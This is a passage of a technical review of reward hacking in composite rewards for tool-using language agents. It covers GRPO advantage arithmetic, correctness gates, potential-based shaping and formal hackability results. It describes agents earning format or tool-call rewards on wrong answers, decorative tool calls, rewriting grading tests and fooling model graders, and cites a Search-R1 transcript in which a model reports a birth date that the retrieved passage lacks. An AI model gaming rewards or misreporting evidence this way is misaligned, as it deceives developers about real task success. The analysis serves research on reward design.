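# Reward hacking and shortcut behaviour in composite rewards for tool-using language agents

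## How tool-using agents are trained and what their rewards contain

A tool-using language agent is a large language model that can use other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a shop's order database. The model writes a request, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

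The score is often a composite reward, a total of several terms that the program computes separately. The outcome term measures whether the agent did the task, such as whether its final answer was correct. The auxiliary terms measure other things the developer wants, such as tidy output, valid tool calls or low cost. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve what the developer meant the reward to measure. Composite rewards allow this because an agent can raise its total through the auxiliary terms while its task results stay flat or fall. It can also learn to make tool calls that contribute nothing to a correct answer. Much of the public evidence comes from open models with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, often in recent preprints, so conclusions about larger systems are partly extrapolation.

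### One question from prompt to reward

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They prompted the model to reason inside one pair of tags, write a query inside a pair of search tags whenever it lacks knowledge, and put its final answer inside a pair of answer tags. When the model closes a search tag, the program pauses generation to run the query and insert the retrieved passages. The loop ends when the model closes an answer tag or reaches its limit on actions. One complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answer, is called a rollout.

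One of their example questions asks where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The model reasons that it needs the company's name and searches for it. The search engine returns a passage about a mixtape, also called "Revenge", which Empire Distribution released in 2017. The model treats Empire as the distributor, searches for its location, and gets a passage that puts the headquarters in San Francisco, California, which it gives as its answer. The scoring program extracts the text between the answer tags and compares it with the reference answer. They match exactly, so the rollout earns a reward of 1. A mismatch would earn 0, and nothing else in the rollout affects the reward.

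Two more of their transcripts show how little can be learned from that number. In one, the model is asked whether the baseball executive Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. It looks up both men and finds Henry's birth date in 1949. It then searches for Hoyer's birth year and gets the same passage as before, which, as printed in the paper, contains no birth date. The model still writes that it found one, December 7, 1973, and answers "John William Henry II". The answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, although Hoyer's birth date presumably came from the model's memory or a guess.

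The other question is about the title of Weezer's debut album. The retrieved passage describes a self-titled album that people often call "The Blue Album". The model answers "Weezer", but the reference answer is "The Blue Album", so the exact-match score is 0. Jin and colleagues count this as a failure, although the passage supports the model's answer rather well. The outcome term is therefore also a proxy, even when it is the only term in the reward.

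### How a score changes the model

The training procedure has one number per rollout and must turn it into a change in the model's parameters. Many of the systems discussed here do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. Each rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets an advantage

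$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above its group's average, and a negative one that it scored below.

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change these probabilities by a large amount in one step. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from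 this calculation, since the model did not write it.

The standard form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the Hoyer transcript were a training rollout with a positive advantage, the update would equally reinforce the repeated search, the apparently invented sentence about the birth date, and the useful search for Henry.

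Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. If correctness is the only reward and all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *ToolVision* (2026) points out this problem for agents that use image tools. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare results. With one success in eight instead of two, the successful rollout's advantage rises to about +2.65. The formula also doesn't distinguish between reward terms, so when all eight answers are wrong but some have better formatting, a format term alone will set the direction of the update.

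### Why developers pay for more than the answer

Developers add terms to the reward partly because a new agent may fail every attempt at a hard task, and a reward for outcomes alone then gives it nothing to learn from. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching the final answer is too coarse a signal for tool use, where one turn may need several calls with several parameters each. *SEARL* (2026) applies the usual remedy. It keeps a yes-or-no outcome reward at the end and adds rewards along the way for a plan that parses, a new tool in the required registration format, and a call that runs and returns valid output.

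Tool calls also have to be machine-readable, because the program cannot run a call with a missing tag or broken code. When a call fails this way, Jin and colleagues insert the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink" into the rollout and let the model try again. Other developers reward correct formatting. The rule-based reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is about as simple as a composite can be. It is the sum of an accuracy term and an equally weighted format term, which rewards the model for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags.

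A correct answer does not show how the agent reached it. *ToolCUA* (2026), which studies agents that can either click through a graphical interface or call a tool directly, notes that task success does not indicate whether the tool use was appropriate or the path needlessly long. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) notes that when a search agent fails, it is often unclear whether the retrieval failed or the model failed to use what it retrieved.

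In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether these problems call for more reward terms. They trained customer-service agents of 8 to 32 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They argue that elaborate rewards can discourage trial and error, and that an agent can't exploit rewards for format or call syntax if there are none. The argument is reasonable, but two details of their set-up qualify it. They first trained the models on about two thousand worked examples to teach them basic tool calling. They also removed from the benchmark's scoring a requirement to tell the customer certain information, because it had interfered with learning correct tool calls. An agent could therefore receive the full reward without telling the customer that information.

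*Search-R1* gives firmer support for outcome-only rewards. Jin and colleagues did not reward searching, and they left out a format term because their models already followed the required structure. Their 7-billion-parameter base model still averaged an exact-match score of 0.431 across seven question sets after training with search, compared with 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. The number of valid searches rose during training even though the reward had no term for them, so an increase in tool calls alone is weak evidence of hacking.

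### The usual auxiliary terms

An auxiliary reward term can be any short program, though in practice the same few kinds recur. *ToolBrain* (2025), a training framework, accepts any Python function as a reward, and one of its examples checks whether the agent searched first.

| Term | What the program computes it from | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Presence and order of the required tags or fields | Whether the content inside the tags is right |
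| Tool-name and parameter matching | Overlap between the agent's calls and a reference list | Whether other calls would have worked as well |
| Execution success | Share of calls or code blocks that run without error | Whether the call had any bearing on the task |
| Call count | Number of calls, against a budget or against sub-tasks solved | Which of the calls were useful |
| Grounding | Overlap between what the tools returned and what the agent then selects or cites | Whether the returned content changed the answer |
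| Cost | Number of steps, length of the transcript or retrieval time | Whether the agent skipped a step it needed |
| Redundancy | Repeated queries or duplicated results | Whether the remaining calls mattered |

Reward terms based on execution are easy to automate. *Tool-R1* (2025) uses two, the share of the agent's code blocks that parse and the share that run without errors. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) combines execution with matching. A call with the right tool name but wrong parameters gets about 0.33, and one with the right structure that fails to execute gets about 0.66.

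The same paper shows why one auxiliary term tends to bring in another. Its main reward measures coverage, meaning how many of the reference steps the agent's calls match. Every extra call is another chance of a match and costs nothing, so coverage alone favours long strings of calls. The remedy is a penalty,

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the budget $B$ grows with the number of calls in the reference solution. At the slack setting in the paper's example, a four-call task has a budget of six. Penalties on calls can overshoot in their turn. *ASTRA* (2026) balances the share of required sub-tasks that the agent solves against the number of sub-tasks it solves per call. When its developers rewarded only the second quantity, the number of turns dropped sharply.

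Grounding is harder to compute, so developers use proxies for it. *ToolOmni* (2026) trains agents that must first find the right tools in a large collection. Its retrieval reward multiplies the share of correct tools that the agent retrieved by the share of retrieved tools that it then selected. This product measures selection but cannot establish that the answer relied on what was selected. To measure efficiency, *ToolCUA* compares the number of steps in a rollout with the average for its group. To address redundancy, some systems described in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) combine an answer reward with format checks and a repetition penalty.

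How the reward terms are combined matters as much as which terms are included. In *DeepSeek-R1* and *ToolRL*, the terms are added, so a rollout can earn one without the other. *ToolCUA* gives the rewards for tool use and path length only when the task succeeds. According to the survey, OTC-PO multiplies correctness by efficiency. Both are correctness gates, meaning that the agent earns auxiliary rewards only when, or to the degree that, it satisfies the outcome term. *ToolVision* instead compares results with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins, then rewards tool use only on questions where the tools helped.

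### ToolRL's reward in full

The reward in *ToolRL* is a useful reference case because it is explicit and later work builds on it. Qian and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, each with a reference answer that contains the expected tool calls. The format term $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if all required fields appear in the same order as in the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

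The correctness term compares the agent's calls $P$ with the reference calls $G$ in three ways. Name matching takes the set of tool names in each and divides the number they share by the number in the two sets together:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

Parameter-name matching does the same with parameter names, for each reference call $G_j$ and the predicted call $P_j$ that the program pairs with it, and adds up the results. Value matching counts the parameters whose values are identical:

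$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

The program looks for the pairing of predicted and reference calls that gives the highest sum of these scores, $R_{\max}$. It divides that by the best possible sum, $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\text{keys}(G_j)|$, and stretches the result to a range from −3 to 3:

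$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} \in [-3, 4]$$

With one reference call and two parameters, $S_{\max}$ is 4, so each matched element is worth 1.5 points. Correctness spans six points and format one, so format is a minor part of the total. Still, a well-formed output with entirely wrong calls scores −2, while a malformed one scores −3. Qian and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They explain in their conference slides that they wanted the policy to have more freedom to adapt to this format and reward. That freedom would presumably help the policy learn reward hacks as much as useful skills.

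*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a reward adds up partial credit for each part of a tool call, a call to the wrong tool can still earn substantial reward if its arguments happen to match the reference. The reward used in *MATCH* gives no credit for arguments unless the tool name is right.

A more basic limit is that "correctness" here means resemblance to a reference call. The program doesn't check what the tool returned or whether the agent used it. The reference is also seldom the only valid solution. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can often make independent look-ups in any order, or request a different number of results, and still be correct. They therefore combine a match to the reference calls with a check of the database's final state, and subtract a penalty for length. State checks can also be wrong. In *Infinity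 Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the database before and after the agent's work but have a language model judge the outcome, because rigid code misjudged some rollouts when the simulated environment failed.

### Four different failures

Researchers and developers use "reward hacking" for several behaviours in tool-using agents, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

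- An agent can earn auxiliary terms on wrong answers. It writes the right tags, makes valid calls, gets the task wrong and still scores above its group. The typical sign is a training reward that rises while held-out accuracy, meaning task success on questions outside the training set, does not.
- An agent can make decorative tool calls, whose results it does not use, on the way to right answers. Reward and accuracy may both look healthy, so neither curve will expose it; somebody has to change or remove what the tool returned and see whether the answer moves. When such calls earn reward, this is tool-call hacking.
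- An agent can choose its tools by an irrelevant cue. Suppose that every training question that needed a calculator happened to contain the word "total". The model could learn to call the calculator whenever that word appears, and it would earn full and deserved reward until it met a question where the word and the need came apart. A learned rule of this kind is a shortcut.
- An agent can tamper with the scorer, for instance by rewriting the tests that grade its code. This needs access to the scoring machinery, which a search agent with an exact-match grader on another machine does not normally have.

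An agent can fool a grader without tampering with it. In *Tool-R1*, a 3-billion-parameter language model grades the answers. If an agent learned to phrase wrong answers so that this model accepted them, the outcome term would be wrong even though the grader was intact. *DeepSeek-R1* reports avoiding learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them in large-scale training.

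Two older ideas, specification gaming and Goodhart's law, explain some of these behaviours. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, and it describes scorer tampering and auxiliary reward on wrong answers well. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. It explains how a format term can fail, since valid output and correct answers may be correlated in ordinary behaviour until training rewards valid output and weakens the correlation. Shortcuts fit neither idea neatly, because the reward may have been right on every training example, and the fault is that the examples did not distinguish the shortcut from the intended behaviour. Decorative calls fit only if some term rewards them. Jin and colleagues' reward had no term for searching, so the second look-up of Jed Hoyer was waste that training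 had failed to remove. If the reward had included a bonus for each valid call, the same search would have increased it.

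## What the arithmetic of a composite reward allows

Some failures of a composite reward follow from its formula, so a developer can work them out on paper before training anything. Reinforcement learning chooses between policies. A policy is the model's whole way of acting, meaning the probabilities with which it writes one thing or another in each situation. Let $p$ be a policy's success rate, $a$ its average auxiliary reward per rollout, and $w$ the weight on the auxiliary terms. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the policy's expected reward is

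$$J = p + w\,a$$

Take a careful policy that makes only the calls it needs and a busy one that makes many more. The busy policy has the higher expected reward whenever

$$w\,(a_{\text{busy}} - a_{\text{careful}}) > p_{\text{careful}} - p_{\text{busy}}$$

The busy policy earns more total reward when its gain in auxiliary reward exceeds its loss in success rate. Suppose the weight is 1, and the careful policy averages 0.3 in auxiliary reward while the busy one averages 0.7. The busy policy then earns more unless its success rate is at least 40 percentage points lower. For example, a careful policy that succeeds on 60% of questions earns 0.9 on average, while a busy policy that succeeds on only 25% earns 0.95.

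This is a failure only if success is all the developer wants. If low cost or good citations also matter for their own sake, the developer may be willing to give up some correct answers for them, at a rate set by $w$.

Auxiliary terms can offset a loss in correctness reward of at most their full range times their weight. In *ToolRL*'s reward, perfect formatting can therefore make up for at most a sixth of the correctness range. A bonus for each tool call has no such limit unless the developer caps the total. At 0.05 per call, twenty extra calls add as much reward as a correct answer worth 1.

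Some developers use a weaker safeguard that makes every successful rollout outscore every failed one. *Tev* (2026) does this for agents that work through long tasks in a workspace of files. It scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 and gives that score a weight of 0.25, so a pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. But this guarantee covers only individual rollouts, and training optimises average reward. A policy that passes half the time and makes no progress in its failures averages 0.625. One that passes 40% of the time and gets nine-tenths of the way in its failures averages 0.635. *Tev* notes that a policy that passes less often can score higher on average when policies sample their actions, as language models do.

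GRPO uses only the total reward for each rollout, so it cannot distinguish two sets of scores with the same weighted sum, as *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains image-captioning models, shows. If the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1, a correct answer with no auxiliary reward gets the same advantage as a wrong answer with an auxiliary reward of 1. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage. Suppose a group contains one careful correct rollout (1.3), two busy correct ones (1.7 each) and a busy wrong one (0.7). The mean is 1.35, so the careful correct rollout gets a normalized advantage of about −0.12, and training makes it less likely.

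### Why a small weight may not protect

A smaller weight works well as a remedy in the trade-off inequality. At $w = 0.1$, the busy policy earns more reward only if it loses less than 4 percentage points of success. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which cancels the weight when all the rollouts fail.

Suppose four rollouts for the same question all give wrong answers, but three have the required format, which adds 0.1 to the reward. The rewards are (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1), with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. The three well-formatted rollouts get advantages of about 0.58 and the other gets about −1.73. If the required format added 1 instead, the rewards would be (1, 1, 0, 1), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the advantages would be the same.

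In general, if every rollout in the group has the same outcome reward $c$, and $s_i$ is the auxiliary score of rollout $i$, then

$$A_i = \frac{(c + w s_i) - (c + w\bar{s})}{w\,\sigma_s + \eta} = \frac{w\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{w\,\sigma_s + \eta} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the auxiliary scores. The approximation holds while $w\sigma_s$ is much larger than $\eta$. At a typical $\eta$ of $10^{-6}$, the weight in the example would have to fall to a few millionths before it mattered. Some software divides by $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do. The two advantages are then 0.50 and −1.50, and the weight cancels just the same.

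*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) states this result formally and adds a condition for rewards with several auxiliary terms. The term with the largest spread in the failed group dominates the advantage, and its weight cancels. The relative weights of two terms matter only when their spreads are similar. An auxiliary term limited to a tiny share of the total reward can therefore still set the whole direction of an update.

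How often this happens depends on how hard the task is. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, this is about 66% when $p$ is 5% and about 17% when $p$ is 20%. The same cancellation occurs when every outcome reward is 1, so the auxiliary terms have the most influence on questions that the model either cannot yet answer or always answers correctly.

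Rewarding format in a failed group need not do harm, since a developer may want the model to learn the format first. It does harm when behaviour that raises the auxiliary score also lowers the chance of success. Wang tested such a case with agents completing tasks in a simulated household, where a bonus rewarded improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. An agent can predict well by staying where nothing changes. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in failed groups were between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and all three runs ended at 1% success or less. A comparable run without the bonus ended near 50%. The advantages were so large because Wang's software compared up to 200 single steps at a time rather than four whole rollouts. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and mostly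 one run per setting, but the lack of a trend across weights is what the algebra predicts.

### What changes without the division

A developer can subtract the group's mean and skip the division, so that the advantages depend on the reward's weight again. In the failed group, they are then +0.025 and −0.075 with a format reward of 0.1, and +0.25 and −0.75 with a format reward of 1. When Wang made only this change, final success rose from 1% to 51.6%, about the same as without the prediction bonus. The bonus no longer lowered success, but it did not raise it either.

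The division also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when reward differences are reliable and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that had the same spread and that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, so an auxiliary term can reduce success even when the agent cannot exploit it.

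Without the division, a term with a small weight may be too weak for the model to learn from. In tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues, models trained without the division never learned the required format. Dropping it also doesn't change the trade-off inequality, because that concerns expected reward. Many optimisers also rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so some of the amplification could return if failed groups fill whole batches for a long time.

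Another option is to discard groups in which every rollout fails. Wang tried this while keeping the division, and the agent ended at 39.6% success. The filter removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

### What a correctness gate changes

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, writes the correctness gate in a general form:

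$$R = S + g(S)\,(A_1 + A_2 + \dots)$$

where $S$ is the outcome term, the $A$s are the auxiliary terms, and $g(S)$ is close to zero for a wrong answer and larger for a right one. The simplest gate is a threshold, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Smoother gates open gradually as the answer score rises.

*What Broke & Why* claims that under a gate, improving the auxiliary terms can't come at the expense of correctness. That is true of a single rollout, since a wrong answer earns no auxiliary reward. It is not true of policies. With a threshold gate and a weight $w$, the expected reward is

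$$J = p\,(1 + w\,a^{+})$$

where $a^{+}$ is the average auxiliary reward on correct rollouts. The busy policy now wins when

$$\frac{p_{\text{busy}}}{p_{\text{careful}}} > \frac{1 + w\,a^{+}_{\text{careful}}}{1 + w\,a^{+}_{\text{busy}}}$$

With the gate, the comparison between the two policies depends on a ratio rather than a difference. If the careful and busy policies average 0.3 and 0.7 on their correct answers and the weight is 1, the ratio is 1.3/1.7, or about 0.76. The busy policy can therefore succeed almost a quarter less often than the careful one and still earn a higher average reward. That could happen if long strings of calls earned more on the questions the agent got right but made it run out of steps on others.

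The table shows the success rate above which the busy policy wins, assuming the averages of 0.3 and 0.7 apply with and without the gate.

| Careful policy's success rate | Plain sum, $w = 1$ | Gate, $w = 1$ | Plain sum, $w = 0.1$ | Gate, $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 68.8% | 86% | 86.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 45.9% | 56% | 57.8% |
| 10% | wins even at 0% | 7.6% | 6% | 9.6% |

The gate helps most when the task is hard. When the careful policy nearly always completes the task, a small weight provides most of the benefit and the gate adds little.

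Large auxiliary terms behind a gate can still greatly distort the ranking. *StructReward* (2026), a reward for models that reason about images, gives a weight of 0.25 to the right answer, 0.10 to format, and a gated total of about 0.86 to consistency and matching the steps of a reference solution. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a policy that is always right but gets nothing from the gated terms scores 0.35. A policy that gets them in full whenever it is right scores more than that at any success rate above about 23%. This is an extreme case, and steps that match a reference usually go with right answers, but the gate doesn't rule it out.

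A strict gate also removes the auxiliary terms' guidance when a new agent most needs it, because if all rollouts fail, they all score zero. *StructReward* leaves its format term outside the gate, which restores some signal but also recreates the failed group worked out earlier, with rewards of 0.1 for good format and 0 for bad. A nearly closed gate has the same problem. If it lets through a hundredth of the auxiliary reward, GRPO's division scales that hundredth back up.

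Many auxiliary terms are penalties, such as those for cost or repeated searches. These need separate treatment because a gate cancels them on wrong answers too, so a wrong answer after forty redundant searches scores the same as one after two. On right answers the penalty applies in full, and if it exceeds 1, a correct rollout scores below a wrong one. Moving the penalties outside the gate discourages wasteful calls on wrong answers again, but in a group where every rollout fails, the one with the fewest calls gets the highest advantage. On hard questions, this could teach an agent to stop searching early.

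Gating a tool-call bonus on the answer reward does not stop decorative calls, because the gate depends only on the answer, not on what each call contributed. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a search agent with a bonus for the number of tool calls, which it multiplies by the answer reward and caps at thirty calls. Calls receive no bonus if the answer is completely wrong, but an agent that has found the answer after three searches can still raise its score by making more calls until it reaches the cap.

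When every rollout in a group is correct, the size of such a bonus hardly matters. Suppose all four answers are right, but three rollouts make a decorative call for a bonus of 0.1 and one answers directly. The rewards are (1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1), and the direct rollout gets a normalised advantage of −1.73. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this effect for a small model that they train on mathematics problems. Their auxiliary term can move a reward by at most 0.05, so it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, but its weight approximately cancels when the whole group gives the same answer. Because they train without reference answers, their gate opens for the group's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the gate rewards wrong answers. Any gate has this problem when its outcome term is mistaken.

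To discourage decorative calls, the gate has to depend on what the call did. *TACO* (2026) does this by giving a tool call credit for the final answer only if the call helped determine that answer.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

There is one kind of bonus that cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it, and researchers call it potential-based shaping. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ the agent can be in. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

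$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The reason is easiest to see when $\gamma = 1$. Over a rollout that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

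$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the end state has zero potential, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change this total, because its actions don't affect the starting state. The result assumes that the potential depends only on the state and, when there is no discounting, that every rollout eventually ends.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a cyclist who moves along a row of positions, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each move. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then gains 1 each time, so the cyclist earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position towards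 the goal, each step back also loses that 3. Going back and forth then loses 2 each time, as it did without the bonus. The slides also quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A bonus for each tool call has the same defect. If the agent learns nothing from a call, it is in essentially the same state as before, so a difference of potentials would be zero, but the agent still receives the bonus. The state could instead be defined as the whole transcript, which gets longer with every call. A potential equal to 0.05 times the number of calls would then add 0.05 to the reward per call. But the potential would also have to return to zero at the end, so an agent that had made twenty calls would lose the full 1.0 when it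 answered, whereas with a per-call bonus it would keep the 1.0.

With that payment included, the bonus would be safe but useless to the form of GRPO that scores whole rollouts. Every rollout for a prompt begins in the same state, so each would receive the same extra $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it. Potential-based shaping can only help a method that credits individual steps. Even there, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several reinforcement learning algorithms it has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is.

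Bonuses used in practice often resemble potential-based shaping without meeting its conditions. *Tev* rewards changes in a progress score but deliberately keeps the final score instead of setting it to zero, which changes the objective. In Wang's household experiments, the potential measured how well the agent predicted what it would observe, so it depended on the policy as well as the state. The bonus summed to at most its weight over a rollout, but GRPO normalised the individual steps, where the differences were still large.

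Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal. A per-call bonus could still be harmless in a particular environment, but someone has to show that it is.

### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question. Given a true reward and a proxy for it, can improving a policy according to the proxy ever make it worse according to the truth? They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

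$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A composite reward and plain success are hackable as soon as one busy policy and one careful policy satisfy the trade-off inequality. Potential-based shaping passes this test, because it shifts the expected reward of every policy from a given start by the same amount.

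Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms reverses the owner's preference, so the proxy and the owner's reward form an unhackable pair.

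That safety depends on the robot making definite choices. If it can act at random, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9, so the two rewards are now hackable.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust the probability of every action in every state by small amounts in any direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums differ in more than scale, some small adjustment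 raises one and lowers the other. The theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, since both contain open sets.

When all randomised policies are considered, any positive weight on a composite reward's auxiliary terms, however small, makes reward hacking possible unless the total ranks policies exactly as success does. Adding a gate doesn't change this, because the gated total is still a reward function.

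Skalse and colleagues prove that if there are only finitely many policies to choose from, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

Language agents fall between these cases. They act randomly, sampling each token from a distribution, but even billions of parameters are too few to adjust every probability independently across all possible transcripts. The policies a network can represent therefore do not contain an open set. For infinite sets of this sort, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable pair and another that does not. Their main theorem also assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on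 the current state and action. A language agent meets both assumptions if the state is the whole transcript and its length is limited. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect that a composite reward is hackable, but not a proof for any particular model.

The definition is also strict, since one misordered pair is enough, however small the difference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a trained policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. Suppose the base policy succeeds on 20% of tasks, and training produces a busy policy that succeeds on 40% when a careful one that succeeds on 60% was available. By this definition no hacking has occurred, although the reward has led training to a policy whose success rate is 20 percentage points below the careful one's.

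### Whether training finds the exploit

These results compare policies but don't predict where training will end up, because it may never reach the policy that the reward ranks highest. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

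GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. An exploit that appears in one rollout in a thousand turns up in about 0.8% of groups of eight, or about 80 groups in 10,000. If the other seven rollouts have equal scores and the exploit scores higher, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, however small the difference. Models already write tags and make extra calls often, so GRPO has many examples to reinforce when auxiliary terms reward these behaviours. Tampering with a scorer may take several unusual steps in the right order, which the model may never produce by chance.

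The terms also differ in how easily the model can improve them. Liu and colleagues argue that the model often maximises a much easier objective first, whatever the weights. The trade-off inequality does not account for difficulty. It also treats success and auxiliary reward as separate quantities, but they can rise together. In *Search-R1*, the number of valid searches grew although nothing rewarded it, presumably because searching helped the model answer. A bonus for searching would have looked harmless there, at least until more searches stopped helping.

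The proxy and the true reward can also diverge suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both rose for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A developer who compared the two only in the early stage would have had no warning of the collapse.

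## Records of training runs in which reward rose and accuracy fell

Training records can show that reward rose while accuracy fell in an actual run, and sometimes what the agent was doing at the time. Developers mostly write up the failures they noticed, so the records can't show how often this happens. They also rarely establish the cause unless someone repeats the run with one thing changed.

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a detailed record of training a search agent. The book, which is also the source of the general formula for a correctness gate, covers one practitioner's runs on a small number of GPUs. Verma lists retractions and unfinished experiments along with the results, so readers can check the claims against one another.

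### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Training on correctness alone had stalled, partly because of the limit on turns per question. When Verma raised the limit to four, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 percentage points. But the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored what it found, so Verma added reward terms for the behaviour itself.

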